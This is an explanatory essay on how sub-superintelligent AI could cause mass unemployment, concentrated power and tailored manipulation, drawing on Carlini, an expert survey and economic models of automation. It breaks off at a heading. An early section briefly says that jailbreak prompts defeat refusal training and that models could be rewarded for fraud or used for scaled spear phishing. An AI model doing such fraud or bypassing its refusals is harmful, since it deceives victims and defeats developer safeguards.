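# Unemployment, Concentrated Power and Personalised Manipulation from AI Short of Superintelligence

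## What are the three concerns, and why do they not require superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Debate about its dangers often focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks and might escape human control. Many researchers also expect serious harm from weaker systems. Three of the harms they describe are mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power, and large-scale manipulation tailored to individuals. People and institutions would cause these harms by using AI for ordinary or bad purposes, without the AI needing any aims of its own.

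### Recognising each harm

Mass unemployment means joblessness that stays well above the level of a bad recession for years. US unemployment reached about 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and nearly 15% in April 2020, but neither rise would qualify, because unemployment fell both times as the economy recovered. The disappearance of a single occupation would not qualify either if its workers found other jobs. Economists call it technological unemployment when technology eliminates jobs faster than workers find new ones. The worry is that AI could make this gap very large and lasting.

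Power concentration means that a small group gains economic or political control that others can no longer check. A company with a huge market share or a president with a large majority has a lot of power, but competitors, courts, voters and disobedient staff can still limit it or take it away. The harm begins when those limits stop working, and it is worst when nobody can restore them. Power concentration is harder to spot than unemployment because no agency publishes a monthly figure for it, and people may not find out that they can't reverse it until they try.

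Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can judge. Micro-targeting is choosing or writing a message for a person or small group based on data about them, and it need not be manipulative. For example, a campaign might tell a diabetic voter what its candidate would do about the price of insulin, and the voter can weigh that information. The campaign would be manipulating the same voter if it invented an insulin shortage to frighten them. The concern is that AI could combine the two practices by fitting messages to the particular fears or loneliness of millions of people at once, and so bypass their judgement.

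### How capable AI is now

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which learn from text and can then converse, write and, with tools such as a web browser, carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do all or nearly all the work humans can do, and superintelligence would be more capable still. Definitions of both terms vary. Ability also improves unevenly, so a system can be far better than the best humans in one field and poor in another.

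That is roughly the position in December 2026. The strongest models work as agents, planning and taking a series of actions with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. But they do not yet do nearly all human work, so by the definitions above they are not AGI, and they are even further from superintelligence.

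### Harm from AI that works as intended

The three social harms can occur even when AI does exactly what its operator wants, whereas fears of superintelligence usually involve AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) argues that the danger comes more from AI being cheap and obedient than from it being brilliant.

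AI can replace workers without matching their ability if it is good enough for its price. Banks make callers work through automated menus because menus cost less than staff, and because some callers find their answer or give up. Carlini expects language models to spread for the same reasons. If a model could settle perhaps 70% of questions, a bank would have a strong motive to install it, whether or not callers liked it. Once a company has a model that can do a job, it can also run a million copies, whereas it must train each new employee from scratch.

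The concern about power is that AI models are obedient. A government that wants to watch its critics has always needed people to do the watching, and some of them refuse or talk to the press. Carlini argues that a model will never refuse, which is too strong because developers train models to turn down harmful requests. But as he points out, users can defeat that training with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and a model has little means of checking whether a user's stated purpose is true. A government that trains its own model can also decide what the model refuses.

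Carlini's example of tailored deception is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one victim, perhaps posing as the victim's boss. A human needs hours or days to research the target, so the method is worthwhile only against people with a lot to lose. A model might do the same research in minutes or hours for a tiny fraction of the cost, and keep up a long conversation with the victim. Carlini adds that developers already train chatbots to produce answers that people prefer. A fraudster could use the same technique to reward a model for successful fraud.

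### Misuse and structural harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt or exploit someone, as in fraud. Structural harm results from many ordinary decisions, each lawful and often sensible for whoever makes it. If a bank and a thousand other firms replace their call centres with AI in the same year, for example, they may together leave a great many people without work, though none of them means to do harm.

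*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to an expert survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts large-scale disinformation and targeted manipulation under "malicious actors & misuse", and unemployment and the centralisation of power under socioeconomic harm. This division doesn't quite separate deliberate harms from unintended ones. A general who uses AI to plan a coup concentrates power on purpose, while an entertainment app that adjusts its feed to hold each viewer's attention may end up exploiting lonely people without anyone intending it. The survey does have a separate category for personalised misinformation that traps people in "filter bubbles", and its definition doesn't mention a malicious actor.

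The distinction between misuse and structural harm matters mainly because the remedies differ. A developer can train its models to refuse misuse, a platform can close an account, and a court can punish the offender. Structural harm often has no culprit to stop. MIT FutureTech suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for such harm, and that governments may also need competition policy and labour protections.

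### How much ability each harm needs

Carlini ranks the dangers of AI on a single scale, by how capable a model must be to cause them. In March 2025 he judged that large-scale phishing needed models not much better than those of the day, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment "quite a bit better" ones. Human extinction, he thought, would take models that dominate humans at basically every task. He came to this view partly through a mistake. In 2019 he went to an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2, an early language model, to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks GPT-2 did no damage only because it was not capable enough.

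He named no level of ability for tailored propaganda or concentrated power, but his reasoning allows a guess. Propaganda tailored to one reader takes much the same skills as a phishing message, so it should need about as much ability. A ruler who wants to do without officials and police needs AI that can do their jobs, so that route to power should need at least as much ability as mass unemployment. AI surveillance would help the same ruler much sooner.

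Models have since passed the levels that Carlini gave for phishing and surveillance. Phishing was close even when he wrote, since researchers had already found that language models made it work significantly better than standard templates did. He expected the damage to come from the scale of such attacks, not from any great intelligence behind them. He set aside models that could find unknown flaws in major software because they were a more obvious danger, and models now find such flaws in large numbers. Law and access to data now limit surveillance more than the models' abilities do.

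It is harder to say how capable AI must be to cause high unemployment. The models of December 2026 are surely quite a bit better than those of March 2025, yet US unemployment is nowhere near 10%, a level that would only match a bad recession. Carlini gave at least a one-in-ten chance that unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if governments did nothing. Perhaps the capability threshold is higher than he supposed, or perhaps employers need years to reorganise around models that are already capable enough. His description of the threshold is too vague for us to tell which.

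The ordering also depends on AI improving gradually. Carlini concedes that if models went from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, superintelligence would arrive before people had reacted to the lesser harms. He thinks such a fast jump is unlikely.

### What 272 experts expect

A survey offers another kind of evidence about how serious these harms might become. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then answer again. The three rounds took place monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

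The experts considered 24 risks but rated severity only for those they claimed to know about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The scale covers ten kinds of harm. The table paraphrases the wording for three of them, and MIT FutureTech give the full version.

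| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic suppression of voters |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
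| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 was 18% under business as usual and 11% with mitigations. For inequality and unemployment, it was also 11% with mitigations. These were two of only five risks, out of 24, that stayed above 10% with mitigations. One expert thought power centralisation was especially hard to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to gain from it.

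The averages for manipulation were lower. The survey splits it into "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" and "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and both averaged between 5% and 10% with mitigations. A related risk, false or misleading information, was 12.8% under business as usual, but it covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to pick the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

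MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a loss of $100 billion, about a third of one per cent of annual US output, would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. If lost wages count as financial loss, two million people each losing a $50,000 job for a year would reach that threshold. In the United States, that would raise unemployment by little more than one percentage point, which is far short of mass unemployment. The threshold for harm to democracy is much higher, and an authoritarian takeover that people could later reverse might rank only as severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

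The categories are also broader than the harms defined above. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and "inequality and unemployment" includes worse jobs as well as lost ones. The 18% is therefore not the chance of a dictatorship, nor is the 11% the chance of mass joblessness.

These figures are also averages of experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies. They rest on fewer people than the full panel of 272, since 80 experts claimed expertise in power centralisation and 66 in inequality and unemployment. The 95% confidence interval around the 18%, from 12.1% to 24.8%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not about the future. Individual experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and power centralisation has no historical record from which to calculate a rate. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried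 than other experts. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do.

The description of mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have pictured strict regulation where another pictured a few voluntary measures. This makes the fall from 18% to 11% harder to interpret. The researchers also point out in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the risks should not be added together, because the categories overlap and one harm may set off another. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Kristin Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the harms are not certain to happen, but that experts think they deserve attention now.

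## How could AI cause mass unemployment?

AI could replace many workers without causing mass unemployment. A firm that saves money with AI may cut its prices and sell more, its customers may spend their savings on something else, and its former staff may move to jobs that AI cannot do or that did not exist before. Economists who expect little unemployment think these adjustments will work much as they did for earlier machines. More worried economists think AI may spread too fast for firms and workers to adjust, or may take over the new jobs as well.

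### A task is not a job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. These products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help to draft reports. Yet the US has a persistent shortage of radiologists, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

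Hinton was largely right about the technology, but reading scans is only one task in a radiologist's job. Radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, discuss it with other doctors and sign the report. The economist Luis Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk that they spend only 30% of their working time looking at scans. Software that read every scan perfectly would therefore leave most of the job. It could still reduce the number of radiologists, because a hospital with the same number of patients would need only 70% as many hours of their work. But an ageing population needs more scans, which is part of the reason for the shortage of radiologists.

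Radiology may be a poor guide to how AI will automate other jobs. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and claims that AI can beat doctors even at bedside manner. Hospitals also need, by law, a qualified doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, whereas a firm can usually replace its call-centre staff as soon as it likes.

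### How automation removes and creates work

Many economists who study automation start from tasks rather than jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Making a product involves a set of tasks, and a firm gives each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When AI improves, firms move some tasks from workers to machines. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives customer enquiries as an example. The firm then needs fewer hours of human work for the same output, which economists call the displacement effect.

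Automation can also increase the demand for human work. When it makes a product cheaper, customers can buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This is the productivity effect. New technology also creates tasks in which people have the advantage, as the internet created work for web designers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

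These effects will not necessarily cancel out. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly.

### How much more will people buy?

Whether an industry sheds workers depends largely on how much more people buy when its product gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, written here as e. A 1% fall in price raises sales by about 0.5% if e is 0.5, and by about 2% if e is 2.

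Take a product whose only cost is labour. AI takes over 40% of that labour for free, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls by 40%. Sales rise to 0.6^(−e) times their old level, but each unit now needs only 0.6 times as much labour. Employment therefore becomes this fraction of its old level:

0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1−e)

The table shows the result for three elasticities, with the old level set at 100. The last column differs only in assuming that AI costs half as much as the labour it replaces.

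| Elasticity (e) | Sales, free AI | Employment, free AI | Employment, AI at half the cost of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 | 67 |
| 1 | 167 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 278 | 167 | 94 |

When AI is free and the elasticity, e, is 1, extra sales create exactly as many jobs as AI removes. Employment falls if e is lower and rises if it is higher. When AI costs half as much as labour, the price falls by only 20%, so sales grow less and employment drops in all three cases. Elasticity would have to be about 2.3 to prevent any drop. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace. Such machines displace as many people as much better ones would, but they lower prices less.

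The same formula can be used to check a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. The economist Joshua Gans examines when this would be true in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If AI is free, employment becomes 0.1^(1−e) of its old level, so everyone keeps their job only if e is at least 1, which means that customers must buy at least ten times as much. People might well want ten times as much software, but probably not ten times as many tax returns. If e is 0.5, about 68% of the jobs would disappear.

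Gans points out that quality can rise as well. A lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents can spend more time on strategy, and the better service may attract customers whom a lower price alone would not. He and Avi Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It works best where one weak part lowers the quality of the whole service, because the worker's extra attention then goes to that part.

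Job losses in one industry do not necessarily cause unemployment in the whole economy. When AI is free and e is 0.5, customers spend 23% less on the product, and the industry employs 23% fewer people. If those customers spend the difference on other things that people make at similar wages, other industries will need as many new workers as this one has lost. If AI is not free, some of the money goes to its owners, and jobs then depend partly on how they spend it. Employment could still fail to recover fully if the displaced workers are slow to get the new jobs, or if AI is taking over work in the other industries too.

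### Jobs that come apart and jobs that don't

The example assumed that AI could cleanly take over 40% of the work, but real jobs may not divide so easily. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on a job depends on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest. In a "weak bundle", separation is cheap, so AI takes the task and the human role narrows. Employment can then fall if demand is inelastic enough. In a "strong bundle", separation is expensive, so AI helps the worker without replacing them.

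Garicano gives examples in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Much of a travel agent's work was a weak bundle, because customers could search for flights and buy tickets online themselves. The United States now has over 60% fewer travel agents than at the peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents plan more expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Accountants have a stronger bundle, because besides recording transactions they apply tax law to particular clients and carry the legal risk of signing audits. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants a 94% chance of automation, but the United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show the number growing by 5% over a decade. The same projections show a 6% fall for bookkeeping and accounting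 clerks, who mostly record transactions.

Pay and employment often move in opposite directions, as with travel agents, who have become fewer but better paid. Gans explains this with work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If a machine takes over the easier tasks in a job, fewer people are qualified for what is left, so pay can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while pay falls.

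Garicano thinks three things keep a job's tasks from being split between AI and people. Customers' needs may be hard to predict. A routine call about a bill can turn into a delicate complaint, and passing callers back and forth between AI and staff is expensive. Doing one task may also make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist who has spoken to a patient reads the scan more accurately. And if a person signs something AI drafted and it goes wrong, it may be hard to tell whose fault it was, so banks and regulators want a person they can hold responsible.

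He adds that besides processing information, managers decide which department gets the money, and people accept such decisions partly because they can blame or dismiss whoever made them. This is a main theme of *Messy Jobs*, his 2026 book with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of his July talk, AI replaces people only once it can complete the work alone. He compares this to the difference between cruise control and a self-driving car. The messier a job is, the more capable AI has to be before it can replace people. Garicano expects only a few per cent of jobs to consist of clean, easily checked tasks, and most to stay in what he calls the messy middle.

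This is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will vanish quickly, but a weaker reason to expect the number of jobs to stay the same. A law firm may always need a partner to sign its advice, but that partner might supervise AI instead of ten junior lawyers. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that a strong bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role below it. The bundle may also weaken as it gets easier to pass work between people and AI. Garicano regards this unbundling as the real threat to workers, and he accepts that AI could in principle acquire legal standing. He limits his conclusion that there will be no mass unemployment to rich economies that can pay for the transition. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that there is not yet much direct evidence on how AI is changing the mix of tasks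 in real projects.

### Why speed matters

Even a healthy economy has some unemployment, because people are always losing or leaving jobs and need time to find new ones. Let s be the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal. If u is the unemployment rate, that means s(1 − u) = fu, which gives:

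u = s / (s + f)

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 24% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 4.0%. If job losses double to 2%, unemployment rises to 7.7%. If the unemployed also take twice as long to find work, so that only 12% find a job each month, it reaches 14.3%.

The same amount of automation can therefore do much more harm if it happens quickly. Suppose that AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs, on top of normal losses of 1% a month. Over twenty years, that would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the monthly rate of job loss, and unemployment would be only about 4.3%. Over two years, it would add about 0.8 points, and unemployment would move towards 7.1%. If such rapid automation also halved the rate at which people found jobs, unemployment would move towards about 13%.

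The rate at which people find jobs could easily fall, because thousands of people with the same unwanted skill would be competing for the same vacancies, and some would need to retrain or move. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares the speed of AI adoption with a finite capacity to adjust, using US survey data and records from public employment programmes. AI may also fill the vacancies itself. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI applicants need no time to search, so they take whatever openings exist, and the number of openings depends on the demand for products. In the simulation, AI ends up doing about a third of the work.

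Firms can therefore raise unemployment without dismissing anyone. If they stop replacing people who leave, s stays at 1%, but school leavers and job seekers have fewer vacancies to apply for. Halving f alone takes unemployment to 7.7%, as doubling job losses does. Payroll figures that show few layoffs could be consistent with either a healthy job market or one with little hiring.

But speed alone is more likely to cause a few bad years than a permanent crisis. Once the wave of job losses is over and hiring recovers, the formula gives 4% unemployment again. For unemployment to stay at 14%, an extra 1% of workers would have to lose their jobs every month, or about 12% a year, and finding another job would have to stay hard. That could happen if AI kept improving fast enough to take over the jobs people had just moved into. Lasting mass unemployment probably requires much more capable AI than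 a single wave of layoffs does.

### When AI can do nearly all work

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks help to replace lost ones, but this may stop working if AI becomes general enough. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary skills. For example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, defines a goal, writes a draft, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all these things long before the job existed. AI that had mastered the elementary skills could do the new jobs from the start.

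Korinek and Suh rank elementary tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. As computing gets cheaper, machines can perform more of them, and people do the rest. The economy needs some of every task. Wages depend on whether labour or capital, which includes machines and computers, is scarcer.

Suppose that an economy has 100 tasks, 1,000 units of capital and 100 units of labour, and that a unit of either gets the same amount done in a task that both can do. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets 20 units of capital, while each human task gets only 2 units of labour. Labour is scarce, so a worker earns far more than a unit of capital. When machines can do 80 tasks, each machine task gets 12.5 units of capital and each human task gets 5 units of labour. When they can do about 91, every task gets about 11 units of one or the other. Labour is then no longer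 scarce, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

Wages can fall sharply even if some essential tasks can only be done by people, contrary to a common argument for optimism. Such bottlenecks push wages up at first. In Korinek and Suh's version of this example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of the tasks. They then fall by about 85%, even though machines still can't do roughly a tenth of the tasks, because everyone who has lost other work competes to do that tenth.

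More capital can prevent the fall in wages. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, labour would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of the tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the critical speed is 18% of the remaining human tasks automated each year. Wages keep growing at slower speeds, and grow fastest at 9% a year, but they collapse if automation stays above 18% for long enough. These speeds depend on assumed rates of saving and productivity, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

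Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks a year, never all of them | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of difficult ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

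With the paper's starting values, a wage "collapse" is a fall of about 64% from the initial level. If AI can eventually do every task, no amount of saving prevents this. The bout of automation is the scenario most relevant to AI short of AGI. In it, wages collapse even though AI never learns to do every task, and they recover only when investment catches up.

Korinek and Suh also show that their results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even with slow automation, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. But if AI speeds up research enough, the productivity growth can make wages rise again after a collapse. The model cannot establish which effect would be stronger.

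### Wages tied to the price of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less gloomy conclusion about pay. It describes an economy in which AI could do any work, given enough computing capacity, or "compute". Compute in this economy grows without limit, but using it for one task always takes it away from another. A data centre that replaces an accountant, for example, cannot use the same chips to design a drug.

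He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and may include producing energy and food, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful or pleasant, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, though people may keep doing it too. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

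The cost of compute then sets an upper limit on wages. If an employer could rent enough compute for $30,000 a year to do an accountant's work, nobody would pay the accountant more than that. But the accountant's wage wouldn't fall to zero, because each person who works frees some compute for another use. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, because employers would otherwise have reason to automate their work.

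The principle of comparative advantage, from trade theory, seems to offer workers better protection. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more. By the same reasoning, even if AI were better than people at everything, there should still be work for people where AI's advantage over them is smallest.

Restrepo agrees that people could still work, but not that this would keep their wages growing. If AI did half of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, the human half would limit output, because compute would grow and the number of people would not. The price of the human half would then rise until it was worth using compute for that work too. He compares AI to a very large country that trades with a small one. The large country produces both kinds of goods and so sets their relative price, which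 the small one has to accept.

Comparative advantage can also be a poor guide to dividing work inside a firm. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, several of which AI can perform in an unbroken chain. It shows that giving each step to the person or AI with the comparative advantage isn't always best. One reason might be that interrupting the chain for a person to do a single step loses more than the person's skill adds.

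Workers' share of income shrinks as compute grows. In Restrepo's model the labour share can be at most

H / (Q + H)

where H is all human work, measured by the compute needed to replace it, and Q is all the compute in the economy. If Q is nine times H, the labour share is at most 1/10, or 10%. If wages total 100, for example, compute earns 900. If compute then grows tenfold, it earns 9,000 while wages still total 100, and the labour share is about 1%. Workers are no poorer than before, but almost all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

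That could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together could perform about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as many operations as a brain performs, then even on the lower estimate, compute would have to grow about 700,000-fold before it could do nine times the work of eight billion people. Algorithms that need fewer operations than a brain would reduce the growth needed, perhaps by a lot.

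### Would workers be poorer?

Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as before it. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so they would stay outside it only if together they earned at least as much there. This holds for workers as a group, so a translator could still lose most of their income while a plumber gained.

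In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas people today already work alongside many machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is the same as it would be if machines could do nothing. Today's wages are much higher, because machines make scarce human work more productive. Full automation could therefore leave workers no worse off than they would be without any automation, but still cut their pay by 64% from today's level.

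The zone without AGI also needs land, energy and materials, which data centres and automated factories would use too. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if these resources are scarce. He expects AGI to increase their supply, and he shows that even if they were scarce, the total income from labour and natural resources would not fall. But wages could fall while income from resources rose, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

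Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace everyone. Fans watch athletes to see human effort and achievement, so a faster robot would be no substitute. People also spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If they want humans to provide these services, wages for this work might keep rising with the rest of the economy.

There is some evidence that people will pay more for things made or done by humans. Garicano, in Silicon Continent, describes an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel that measured how much extra people pay to own something others can't have. This premium halved when a machine had made the item. Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality and live performance as AI makes other things cheap. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough "nostalgic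 jobs", such as priest and judge, for humans.

Restrepo answers that enough compute may make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because they preferred a human one. His argument seems right for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but wrong for sport. Much paid work is somewhere in between, and nobody knows how many people human-only services could employ. Garicano doubts that such services could employ the hundreds of millions who are neither carers nor artisans, so he thinks messy office jobs matter more.

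The transition may matter more to people alive today than its end point. If compute is the limiting factor, Restrepo expects AI to take over tasks gradually, so workers would have time to move to other work and total wages would keep rising. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, employers can adopt each advance as soon as it arrives. A group of workers could then lose the last task that only they could do, and their pay would drop suddenly.

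Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, and possibly a slow one. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that chip improvements have slowed. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors rose by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. However, their own figures for language models suggest that automation could be faster, since better algorithms alone were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. A firm can also use the same language model for many tasks, so the cost of building a vision system for one factory may be a poor guide to the cost of automating work with a language model.

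### Low pay, unemployment and leaving the workforce

Neither Restrepo's model nor Korinek and Suh's includes unemployment. Both assume that wages fall until employers want to hire everyone who is willing to work, so the harm is low pay. In reality, wages can't always fall that far. A minimum wage may leave some people unable to find a job, and others may decide not to work if a job pays less than unemployment benefit or the cost of childcare and commuting.

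These outcomes show up very differently in official statistics. People count as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. A hypothetical town has 100 people in its workforce, of whom 96 have jobs and 4 are looking for one. AI then takes over the work of ten of the 96.

| What the ten do next | Unemployment rate | Number of the 100 in work |
|---|---|---|
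| Look for work and find none | 14% | 86 |
| Give up looking | 4.4% | 86 |
| Take worse-paid jobs | 4% | 96 |

If all ten stop looking for work, the unemployment rate hardly moves, because they no longer count as part of the workforce. Some may be content, like a 63-year-old who retires early on a good pension, but others would take a job if they thought there was one. If all ten take worse-paid jobs, the rate doesn't change at all, even if each has lost half their income.

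The same AI could therefore cause more unemployment in a country with a high minimum wage than in one with no minimum wage and little state support. In the second country, people would have to accept whatever work they could get, so more of the harm would be poverty among people with jobs.

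## What has AI done to employment so far, and what do forecasters expect?

US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. Employers are laying off few workers, but they are not hiring many either. In September, layoffs equalled 1% of employment and hires equalled 3.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record.

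The United States does not have mass unemployment. But weak hiring most hurts people starting their careers, and most of the evidence that AI has already reduced employment is about them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In August 2026, three Stanford researchers updated their 2025 study of these records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month.

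The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. Their main measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-4 to rate how easily such models could automate each task. A second measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, tracks what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do and separates uses that replace human work from uses that complement it. A high score on either measure doesn't by itself mean that a job is about to disappear.

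Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement of workers. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is now about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

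The 19% gap compares exposed jobs with other jobs, so it doesn't measure how many young workers are out of work. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 workers in this age group had jobs in the two most exposed groups, and 43 had other jobs. An 11% fall in the exposed jobs leaves about 51, and a 10% rise in the others makes about 47, for a total of 98. If six of the 57 had instead moved to less exposed jobs, the gap would be 21%, even though all 100 people would still be employed. The actual loss of about 2% is small, but every older age group gained jobs over the same period.

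The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, rather than dismissing more of them. After 2022, young workers left their jobs less often, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If firms had been replacing existing staff with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen. Layoffs may still have increased in some places, since Hyman and colleagues found some signs of this among exposed graduates in California.

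The effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to replace work. Where they use it mainly to complement work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is a better substitute for textbook knowledge, which new graduates have, than for know-how picked up on the job. They found little change in base pay, although their records leave out bonuses and shares.

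### Other explanations for the gap

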